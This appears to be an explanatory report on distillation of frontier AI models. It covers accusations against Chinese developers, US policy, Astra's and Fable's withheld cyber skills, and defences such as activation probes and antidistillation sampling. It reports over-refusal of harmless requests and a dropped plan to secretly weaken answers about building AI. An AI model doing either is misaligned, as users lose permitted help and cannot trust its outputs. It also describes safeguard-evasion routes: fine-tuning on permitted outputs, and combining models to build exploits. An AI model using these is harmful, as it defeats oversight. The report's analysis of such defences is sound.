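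Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own platforms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The quick switch is weak evidence by itself, since ordinary customers also move to new models. The matches to people and product plans are stronger evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them.

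### Skills without safeguards

Anthropic argues that training other models on Claude's answers is a danger to the public as well as to its business. Claude has safeguards against helping people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model trained on its answers gains the skills but is unlikely to keep the safeguards, and its developer can then supply it to an army or release the weights to everyone.

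The February post supports only part of this argument. It shows which skills Anthropic thinks the companies wanted. None is dangerous in itself, although coding and tool use are useful to an attacker. The post reports no tests of models trained on Claude's answers, so Anthropic is only asserting that the skills passed to the students and the safeguards didn't.

A student model probably won't inherit its teacher's safeguards. It can't acquire an output filter by imitating answers. It can learn refusals only if the transfer set contains them or something related to them, and a developer who wants better coding has little reason to collect refusals. Even Reflection, which wanted its safety teacher's refusals to reach Beam, lost more than half of the improvement.

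But the safeguards also limit what a distiller can take. When Claude refuses a question about a pathogen, the student has to learn the dangerous part from another source. The student's developer can also add its own safety training. Some of Claude's caution might transfer to the student unintentionally, since Tang and Yen found that a teacher's attitude to harm can pass through correct answers to science questions.

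OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a similar claim to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's results to build an imitation without safety guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same base model, only one of them on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, and compare their responses to harmful requests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test.

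The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports a more specific claim that Anthropic made in October, that Zhipu, a Chinese company also called Z.ai, extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US centre that evaluates AI models had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The rating is outside evidence that the model has the skill, but it doesn't show how much of that skill came from the American models.

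The claim about armies and governments also has some support. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, finds documented state use of models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. But a government can use an open-weight model regardless of how its developer trained it, so these cases don't show that distillation made a difference.

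### Replies from China

The US government also accused Moonshot of taking capabilities from an Anthropic model for its Kimi K3, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This denial concerns what caused the gains, so it could be true even if Moonshot's staff did collect Claude's answers.

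Chinese officials defend distillation as a technique. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November, the Chinese side called distillation a standard development technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 1 August, the Communist Party's theory magazine *Qiushi* described distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open to the whole world.

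Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and uses it on its own models. The disagreement is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic bars access from China. But breaking these terms isn't necessarily a crime, and Anthropic has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, objects to distillation for a different reason. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI division to stop distilling any model that ByteDance had not made. The company had distilled OpenAI products until 2023, when it banned distilling closed models, so the new ban adds other companies' open-weight models. *The Information* reported that Zhang wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet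 LatePost reported another motive, that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make Claude hard to overtake.

Both reports are second-hand, but Zhang's reported concern is reasonable. A student model can't learn from a teacher before that teacher is available, and even with several teachers, ByteDance would depend on other companies for each strength.

### Later accusations and Anthropic's defences

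In June, Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of a campaign larger than the three from February combined. SCSP puts the alleged campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The alleged targets were again software engineering and long, multi-step tasks. SCSP also reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

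SCSP reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for all four companies, but its figures for the individual companies add up to 45.35 million. The lower total is the sum of June's 28.8 million and February's rounded 16 million. Both totals are lower bounds, and SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified the counts.

In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI reported an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

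Protected reasoning is the text that a model such as Claude writes for itself before it answers. Distillers want it because it shows how the model breaks a problem down and corrects its mistakes, which the answer alone does not show. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic announced on 12 October that distillers were getting 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before.

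Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that on several recent models, new accounts can no longer edit the conversation around a piece of recorded reasoning. On two of the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, no account can. Anthropic also uses two classifiers to block extraction attempts, has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and charges for some blocked requests.

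These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still be nearly 1,000 in every million. It also says it turned away a significant amount of revenue. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic wants other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to the least protected one.

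Anthropic measured the reduction of 90% to 99% itself, on its own platform. As KultureGeek points out, the figure doesn't show that distillers gave up or aren't using other providers. It also covers only reasoning tokens. A developer can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, although Anthropic said in February that it was working on ways to make those less useful for training.

### Several companies' models as teachers

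The Reuters investigation covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry. Three papers show what this involves:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, on which they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
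- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it, then trained smaller Qwen models on the result.
- In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, to help train a small model to organise such work.

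These projects are quite different from the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The researchers published what they did, and the one training set whose size Reuters gives is far smaller than 13 million exchanges. The investigation shows that training on American models' answers is ordinary practice in China, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts. Reuters also found no government document telling companies to distil American models. Beijing encourages distillation in general, as a way to get cheap AI into factories, and developers have asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

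The first two papers used more than one teacher or helper model, but all came from OpenAI. Evidence that a developer used several companies' models at once comes mostly from accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek, and both have linked activity on their platforms to Moonshot. Anthropic says Zhipu used several American models for GLM-5.3. If these accusations are true, each of the three developers had teachers from at least two companies and would have had little reason to keep their answers separate. Nobody outside these developers has shown which answers went into which model.

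American developers also combine other companies' models, some of them openly. In 2025, Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models on Meta's Llama and trained them partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models. These teachers are open-weight, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, so the dispute over permission doesn't arise.

When one developer withholds a skill, a student model's ability to learn it depends more on the number of available teacher models than on the number of exchanges with any one of them. Claude's refusal to answer a question offers little protection if another model will answer it.

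### The American government's response

On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on what it calls adversarial distillation. The Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports that the administration singled out China. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the memorandum still needed specific ways to hold offenders accountable.

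On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies can't export certain goods without a licence. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

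The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It defines a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to train or improve another model. The definition also requires that the person get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and coordination of the queries, their focus on particular skills, and their timing relative to another model's development. Anthropic's February post relies on much the same evidence.

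Under the bill as introduced, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. A committee of government agencies would decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their U.S. assets. The bill covers only foreign offenders and American-owned closed models, so an American company that trained on a rival's answers would face none of these penalties.

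A company could also widen the definition by rewriting its terms, because a breach of the owner's terms can be enough to meet it. The bill does exclude training that complies with those terms. The Center for Data Innovation, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), supports new legislation because it thinks existing law on computer fraud and trade secrets is probably too weak, but it wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), expects the bill to affect few people and to cost $35 million by 2031.

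The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it and to put Chinese developers on the Entity List. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Only two of the 21 cosponsors listed by The Lobby News are Democrats, but the committee's vote suggests that the bill has bipartisan support.

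Other proposals are narrower. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Depending on how the department interprets "substantially", this could rule out some American models trained on Qwen's or DeepSeek's answers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December.

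As of early December, the administration doesn't appear to have sanctioned any Chinese developer for distillation. The Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November, but that was connected to a dispute over advanced chip exports. Its most important step against Chinese developers that month was a rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts their use of American chips in overseas data centres. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent.

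### How much of the progress came from distillation

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

If Anthropic attributed the campaigns correctly, their query counts were large enough to matter. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more than 30 times the number of answers Thinking Machines Lab used to prepare its mathematics student. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 are about 14 times the size of the training set from Shanghai Jiao Tong.

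But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained from Claude. A coding task may need 50 exchanges, in which case 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. Anthropic itself says that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were passed on to Claude, which would add to the count even if Moonshot never trained on the answers. And even a large number of answers will do little to improve a student model if they contain nothing new to it.

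The Qwen3 results suggest that distillation could make up for a shortage of chips, although an outsider with only Claude's text has to use less efficient methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation matters most for post-training, the later stage that improves a base model at specific tasks. Building the base model still requires a long and expensive first stage of training, in which Claude's answers are little help.

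SCSP compares American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Based on approximate values SCSP read off a chart, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the gap also roughly measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, although the gap on a particular skill, such as cyber tasks, can be wider than the average.

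These numbers don't fit a simple account in which Chinese developers are catching up mainly through distillation. The gap fell most before 2025, over a year before Anthropic's first accusation, and then widened. But Anthropic didn't say when the February campaigns began, and Chinese developers could have been training on OpenAI's models earlier. SCSP concludes that the convergence doesn't establish what caused it, and recognises that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

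The delay between an American release and its Chinese equivalent, which AI Under Heaven puts at roughly four to six months, is not conclusive either. A student model would lag this way because it can only be trained after each new teacher is released, but so would the products of a company that copies its rivals' product ideas or reads their papers.

The most informative evidence of how much developers depend on other companies' answers may be what happens when they can get fewer of them. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Zhipu depended on other companies' answers enough that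 losing access to them slowed it down.

The new limits on overseas computing took effect the same month, and the source expects them to delay the model further, so the two causes of delay will now be hard to separate. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu can still make progress with far fewer of Claude's answers, though GLM-5.4 may have benefited from answers collected earlier.

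## Releasing a model with its dangerous skills withheld

Measures against copying protect all of a model's abilities. Developers also restrict who may use the few that could cause serious harm. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model whose public version refuses some work that is available to a small group of vetted customers.

### Two releases from September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to get into a system or take control of it) without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

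OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access within days. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI let a small group of testers use Astra for these tasks and planned to extend that access to a tier called Daybreak Blue.

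OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse and can switch it to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor Astra's internal activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text and runs a second check. In every conversation, a fast classifier sends messages about hacking or about biological and chemical dangers to a language model that is trained to apply OpenAI's rules and can block the answer. OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly come close to the limits, and may restrict or ban them.

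OpenAI measured how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed two kinds of security work at each level of access:

| | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Mock attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The same models do far better without some of their safeguards, so the low scores with standard access come from the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Daybreak Blue in August as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, which suggests that the classifiers stop more of this work than the model's own refusals do. Blue users still face restrictions, and Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber requests.

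Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. At launch, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards for members of its life sciences verification programme, and planned to do the same for cyber work soon. Enterprise customers also benefit from Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches.

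Fable checks for cyber misuse in two stages. First, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) screens all traffic and flags anything related to cyber work. A separate language model then classifies the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's result together determine which to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

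With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Fable's classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic estimates that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Fable still looks for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need help with those.

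On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rates both one level below Critical and protects them with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic has since added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to its own family.

### What the permitted answers still teach

Both companies left the skill in the weights, rather than trying to remove it as Lee and colleagues did before distillation, because vetted customers want to use it. The safeguards therefore protect only the interface, but they do make the public version a worse teacher of the withheld skill. When the classifiers flag a cyber prompt, someone training a student on Fable's answers gets Opus 4.8's reply instead of the stronger model's.

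But the classifiers score an answer by the harm it could do directly, which predicts poorly what a student model learns from it. One explanation of why a program crashes is harmless and useful, but thousands of them would teach the student a lot about how software fails, which an attacker also needs to know. As with planning and troubleshooting, a filter can hardly block this kind of knowledge without blocking ordinary work.

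*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous domain. The safeguards still helped, since more than half of the gap remained. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

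OpenAI recognises the problem in its list of threats to Astra, which includes users who combine individually permitted steps into something harmful. Anthropic has some evidence of it from tests by Trajectory Labs, a company it hired. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly known flaws. Fable never produced a complete exploit alone, but four sessions ended with a working one, each with help from a second, less capable model.

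Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided. If so, Fable added little in those four sessions. Anthropic could test this prediction by giving the second model the same tasks without Fable.

### Hiding the reasoning and the probabilities

A developer can also try to make permitted answers less useful for training. The most common way is to hide the model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. OpenAI doesn't show Astra's full reasoning to outside users. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes such restrictions as a common response to unauthorised distillation. A developer can instead show a summary, which gives users an idea of how the model reached its answer but omits most of the steps. Anthropic's October measures against the extraction of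 Claude's reasoning have the same purpose.

Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to check. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file, its owner can't see where the mistake began, and outside researchers can't search the reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI itself checks Astra with a monitoring system that reads the reasoning alongside the agent's actions. In some products, the system can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for.

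*Information-Preserving Reformulation* proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that it keeps its content but is less useful for training a student. This made distillation less effective for students with up to 32 billion parameters. The wording may matter partly because the students assigned low probability to the teacher's frequent remarks to itself, even though these contained little reasoning. Improbable tokens have the strongest influence on fine-tuning, so changing such remarks can have a large effect on what a student learns.

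Withholding token probabilities makes distillation slower. Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a 2 a probability of 0.7% of being a 3 and 0.01% of being a 7. An interface that shows probabilities reveals both numbers in one query. If it returns only a randomly drawn answer, an outsider has to estimate them by counting. After $N$ draws, the typical error in the estimate of a probability $p$, as a fraction of $p$, is

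$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

To get this down to 10%, the outsider needs about 14,000 draws for the 3 and about a million for the 7.

But withholding probabilities doesn't stop anyone from training on text alone, which is what the campaigns against Claude allegedly collected. Withholding them also deprives researchers of a simple way to measure how certain a model is of its answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

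A developer can leave its model's reasoning visible but change how the model picks tokens, so that a student learns less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposes having the teacher prefer tokens that are likely under its normal probabilities and would also make a student worse if it trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student will train on the answers, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It also chooses a test, such as a set of mathematics problems. Write $\theta_P$ for the proxy's weights, $p_P$ for its probabilities and $\ell$ for its loss on the test. A small training step that makes token $a$ more likely moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_P(a)$. To a first approximation, the loss on the test then changes in proportion to

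$$h(a) = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)^\top \, \nabla \log p_P(a)$$

If $h(a)$ is positive, learning this token makes the proxy worse at the test. At a temperature of 1, the teacher then draws its next token with probabilities proportional to

$$p_T(a)\, e^{\lambda h(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. At $\lambda = 0$, the teacher writes as usual.

Here is an invented example with three possible tokens:

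| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the proxy, $h$ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Teacher's normal probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| With $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| With $\lambda = 2$ | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

At the weaker setting, the teacher mostly switches from A to B, which was originally almost as likely. At the stronger setting, it picks C nearly half the time, although C originally had only a 5% chance. If C is a wrong step in a calculation, the user gets that wrong step too.

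Calculating $h$ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be very slow. But because $h(a)$ is the rate at which $\log p_P(a)$ changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction $\nabla \ell$, the developer can estimate $h$ for all tokens at once by running two copies of the proxy with slightly different weights and comparing their probabilities. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, co-author Zico Kolter said that each token requires the usual pass through the teacher and two through the proxy.

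The method can lower a student's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of easier mathematics problems, but the developer has to accept some loss of quality. Kolter said it "kind of" works but "is not a practical approach yet by any means".

Later papers describe the loss of quality in more detail. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling made the teacher less accurate on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the protected reasoning is often ungrammatical, contains meaningless tokens or gets stuck repeating itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example of the teacher switching to another language halfway through an English problem. It also warns that a teacher's reasoning can get worse while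 its final answers stay correct. Measuring only answer accuracy would miss this damage, though a user who reads the reasoning would notice it.

An alternative is to let the teacher reason normally and edit the text afterwards. *Trace Rewriting* reports that this reduced students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, roughly what guessing would give. The teacher's accuracy on the same test rose by as much as 34.7%. An increase that large suggests that the rewriting corrected some of the teacher's mistakes as well as disguising its reasoning. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), which also edits finished reasoning, notes that text tends to sound less natural as its protection gets stronger.

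The protection may also not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths and concluded that defences of this kind fail after reinforcement learning. It used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, so results for large models could differ. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on altered reasoning as its main protection.

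Most of these results concern mathematics and general knowledge, which developers want to protect for commercial reasons. A developer that cared only about a dangerous skill could, in principle, use a test of that skill as $\ell$. The teacher would then avoid wording that helps a student learn it and could leave most other text unchanged. It is unclear whether this would work, because useful general methods would also raise a student's score on such a test.

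### What a delay buys

A safeguard can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a skill. Once an open-weight model has the skill, nobody can take it back or check who uses it. Withholding the skill can give defenders a head start before that happens.

AI Under Heaven estimates that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, trail American ones by about four to six months. If the same lag holds for cyber tasks, an open-weight model comparable to Astra would arrive between January and March 2027. The lag could be longer because American companies withhold cyber answers specifically, or shorter if Zhipu did extract cyber skills from American models, as Anthropic alleges. Withholding answers slows only developers that depend on them, not those that develop the skill through their own research.

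Defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to take control of it within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare and should get capable models before attackers use such models at scale. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes meetings with utility companies that together serve more than half of the US population, and announces a pilot to train state, local, tribal and territorial defenders to use the tools.

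How much a delay helps depends on how fast people install the repairs. Suppose a patch is available at the start of a five-month delay. If owners of office computers patch half of the remaining machines every two months, about 82% of the machines will be safe when the delay ends. If owners of factory equipment need a year to patch half of their machines, only about 25% will be safe. This gap is a good reason to give early help to slower patchers such as water and power companies.

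A delay probably helps less in biology than in software. A software company can release a patch within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and produce, and human bodies keep most of their weaknesses. Four to six months might be enough to improve the screening of orders for dangerous materials, but not to make a population immune to an unfamiliar disease.

### Testing beyond the single model

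Developers usually test what a new model will do by itself. To decide on a release, they also need to know what it adds to the models that people already have. Write $A$ for the models already available and $c(A)$ for the most dangerous result that someone could achieve with them, including by training one on another's answers. Releasing a new model $m$ adds

$$c(A \cup \{m\}) - c(A)$$

whereas a test of the new model alone measures $c(\{m\})$.

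A model's score when tested alone can be very different from what its release adds to people's abilities. Imagine a test of some dangerous skill, scored from 0 to 100. The available models reach 30, and the new model scores 5 because it refuses almost everything. With the new model's permitted help, people could reach 45. The release adds 15 points, although the new model looks nearly harmless when tested alone. Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk. If the new model scores 30 but people can't get beyond 30 with all the models together, the release adds nothing, and strict safeguards would mostly inconvenience users.

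Jones and colleagues argue that developers should test combinations of models for misuse, and keep testing after a release because any later model could create new risks. To cover distillation as well, a developer could train a current open-weight model on answers the new model is allowed to give, and measure the open-weight model's dangerous skills before and after. As in the experiments on hidden traits, the test would need a control, such as a second copy of the open-weight model trained on an older model's answers.

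Such a test can't cover every combination of models, and a good result might not hold after the next open-weight release. Publishing the details could help attackers, so outside experts might have to review them in private. The developer also needs a plan for a bad result. When the dangerous part of an answer is obvious, the developer can block it. But if a model can learn the skill from ordinary chemistry or programming answers, the only sure way to prevent that is to withhold those answers too.

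The present safeguards already block some harmless requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Axios reported in August that many cyber defenders had also run into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

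Users can at least see a refusal. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, tells users when Opus 4.8 is answering in its place. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's help, without telling the user, on a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI models, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong objections. Under such a policy, a researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or its developer interfered. Antidistillation sampling would create the same doubt for everyone who reads the model's reasoning.

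Vetted access reduces these drawbacks for people who can get it. Individuals as well as organisations can apply to Daybreak, but they have to verify their identity and secure their accounts, and the most sensitive requests stay blocked. OpenAI is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk. A hospital security team there may face the same attackers as an American one, with less help from the model.
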